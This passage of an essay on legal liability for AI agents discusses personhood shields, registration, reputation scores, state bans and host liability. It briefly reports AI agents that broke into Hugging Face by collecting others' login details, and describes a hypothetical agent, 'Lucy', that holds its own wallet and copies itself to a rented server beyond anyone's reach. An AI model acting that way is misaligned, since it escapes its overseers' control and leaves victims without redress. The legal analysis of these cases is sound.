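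*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that attributing an AI system's conduct to the people behind it achieves in practice what legal personhood for the system would. This seems right as long as a court can find those people and they can pay.

### An AI person with an empty account

A firm could use legal personhood for AI to avoid paying damages. If a rich developer could make its agent a separate legal person with few assets, and owed nothing itself when the agent caused an accident, the developer would have as little reason to take care as a judgment-proof firm, one too poor to pay damages.

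Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", which would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance. In ancient Rome, a *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. The modern requirement would help victims if the owner still had to pay for any damage that the capital or insurance didn't cover. If the owner's liability were capped at that amount, as in Rome, the owner could choose in advance how much of the damage to leave with the victims.

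Salib and Goldstein's proposal creates a less obvious version of the problem. If an AI system really could choose its own contracts and keep its earnings, its developer would have a better argument that it no longer controlled the system and should not be liable for its acts. The law would have to specify how long a developer stays liable after its system becomes independent.

Proposals that rely on a human or corporate principal avoid creating an AI legal person that others could use to escape liability, but the principal may itself be a company with few assets. O'Keefe and colleagues' requirement to check an agent before use would help because it applies whether or not the deployer could pay damages.

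### States that rule out AI persons

American states have started to ban AI personhood, partly because lawmakers and legal experts worry that companies could use it to evade responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Other sponsors of the bans have religious reasons.

Twelve US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). By September 2026, four had enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls laws of this kind premature and too categorical. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, for example, would declare all AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form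 of legal personhood.

Holding a developer liable doesn't require a declaration about sentience, because the developer can owe damages whether or not its model feels anything. A later legislature can repeal laws that make such declarations, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently. As AI Frontiers notes, the laws have little immediate effect because AI systems already lacked legal personality. They mainly stop judges from recognising it.

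Some bills also go further than the shield problem requires. Wisconsin's would have barred AI systems from having legal responsibilities as well as rights, which could have ruled out O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal even though it keeps humans liable. The enacted laws do not address whether AI agents can run an ordinary corporation, which is already a legal person and can have very little money. A more useful law would prevent an AI system's legal status from ever reducing what its developer or deployer owes.

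### When nobody owns the agent

Banning AI personhood does not help a victim who cannot find the AI's owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. The agent would probably still have a legal owner, because a dead person's property normally passes to heirs or to the state, but the heirs might not know it existed. An owner who had deliberately hidden behind anonymous companies would be even harder to find.

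Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which an agent called Lucy opens a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented a system like this, but Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, says that no technical barrier prevents one. California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face break-in because the agents belonged to OpenAI, but investigators might never find out who launched Lucy.

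Legal personality would let a victim sue an AI system, but a judgment is worth little if the court cannot reach the system's money. A bank will obey a court order to hand over funds, but if an AI agent holds the only key to a wallet, nobody else may be able to open it. The agent could also copy itself and carry on under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which owners set up to escape their old company's debts.

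They therefore want agents to register before they can do business. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also proposes registration, partly so that money is available for disputes. If an agent caused harm, a court could cancel its registration, and other agents and model providers would refuse to deal with it. New copies might inherit the old agent's bad record or start on probation.

Lopez calls for a credit system for AI agents, modeled on the records lenders keep on people. Lopez's AI Rights Institute is already building a reputation service called RNWY, which gives an agent a permanent, non-transferable identity, with a score and a history that others can check before dealing with it. An agent that needed to rent computing power would then have a reason to protect its reputation. The institute has an interest in the idea's success, but the mechanism is plausible for agents that want to keep trading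 with people who check reputations.

It would not work unless those people also refused to deal with agents that had no record, because otherwise a badly behaved agent could start again. That would put honest new agents at a disadvantage. Two readers who commented on the institute's article also warned that scores could become a means of coercion if the wrong people controlled them. An agent that steals what it needs also has no use for a good reputation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected other people's login details, so they would not have had to show anyone their own history.

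Ayres and Balkin's rule about hosting may be more useful for an agent like Lucy. A server company could be liable if a reasonable person in its position would have known that the agent might cause harm. The AI Rights Institute objects that making hosts liable would push rogue agents underground without giving the agents any reason to behave. Some hosts would be careless or out of reach. But a legitimate host would have a reason to find out who was renting its servers and to act on complaints, and it could switch the server off without finding Lucy's owner.
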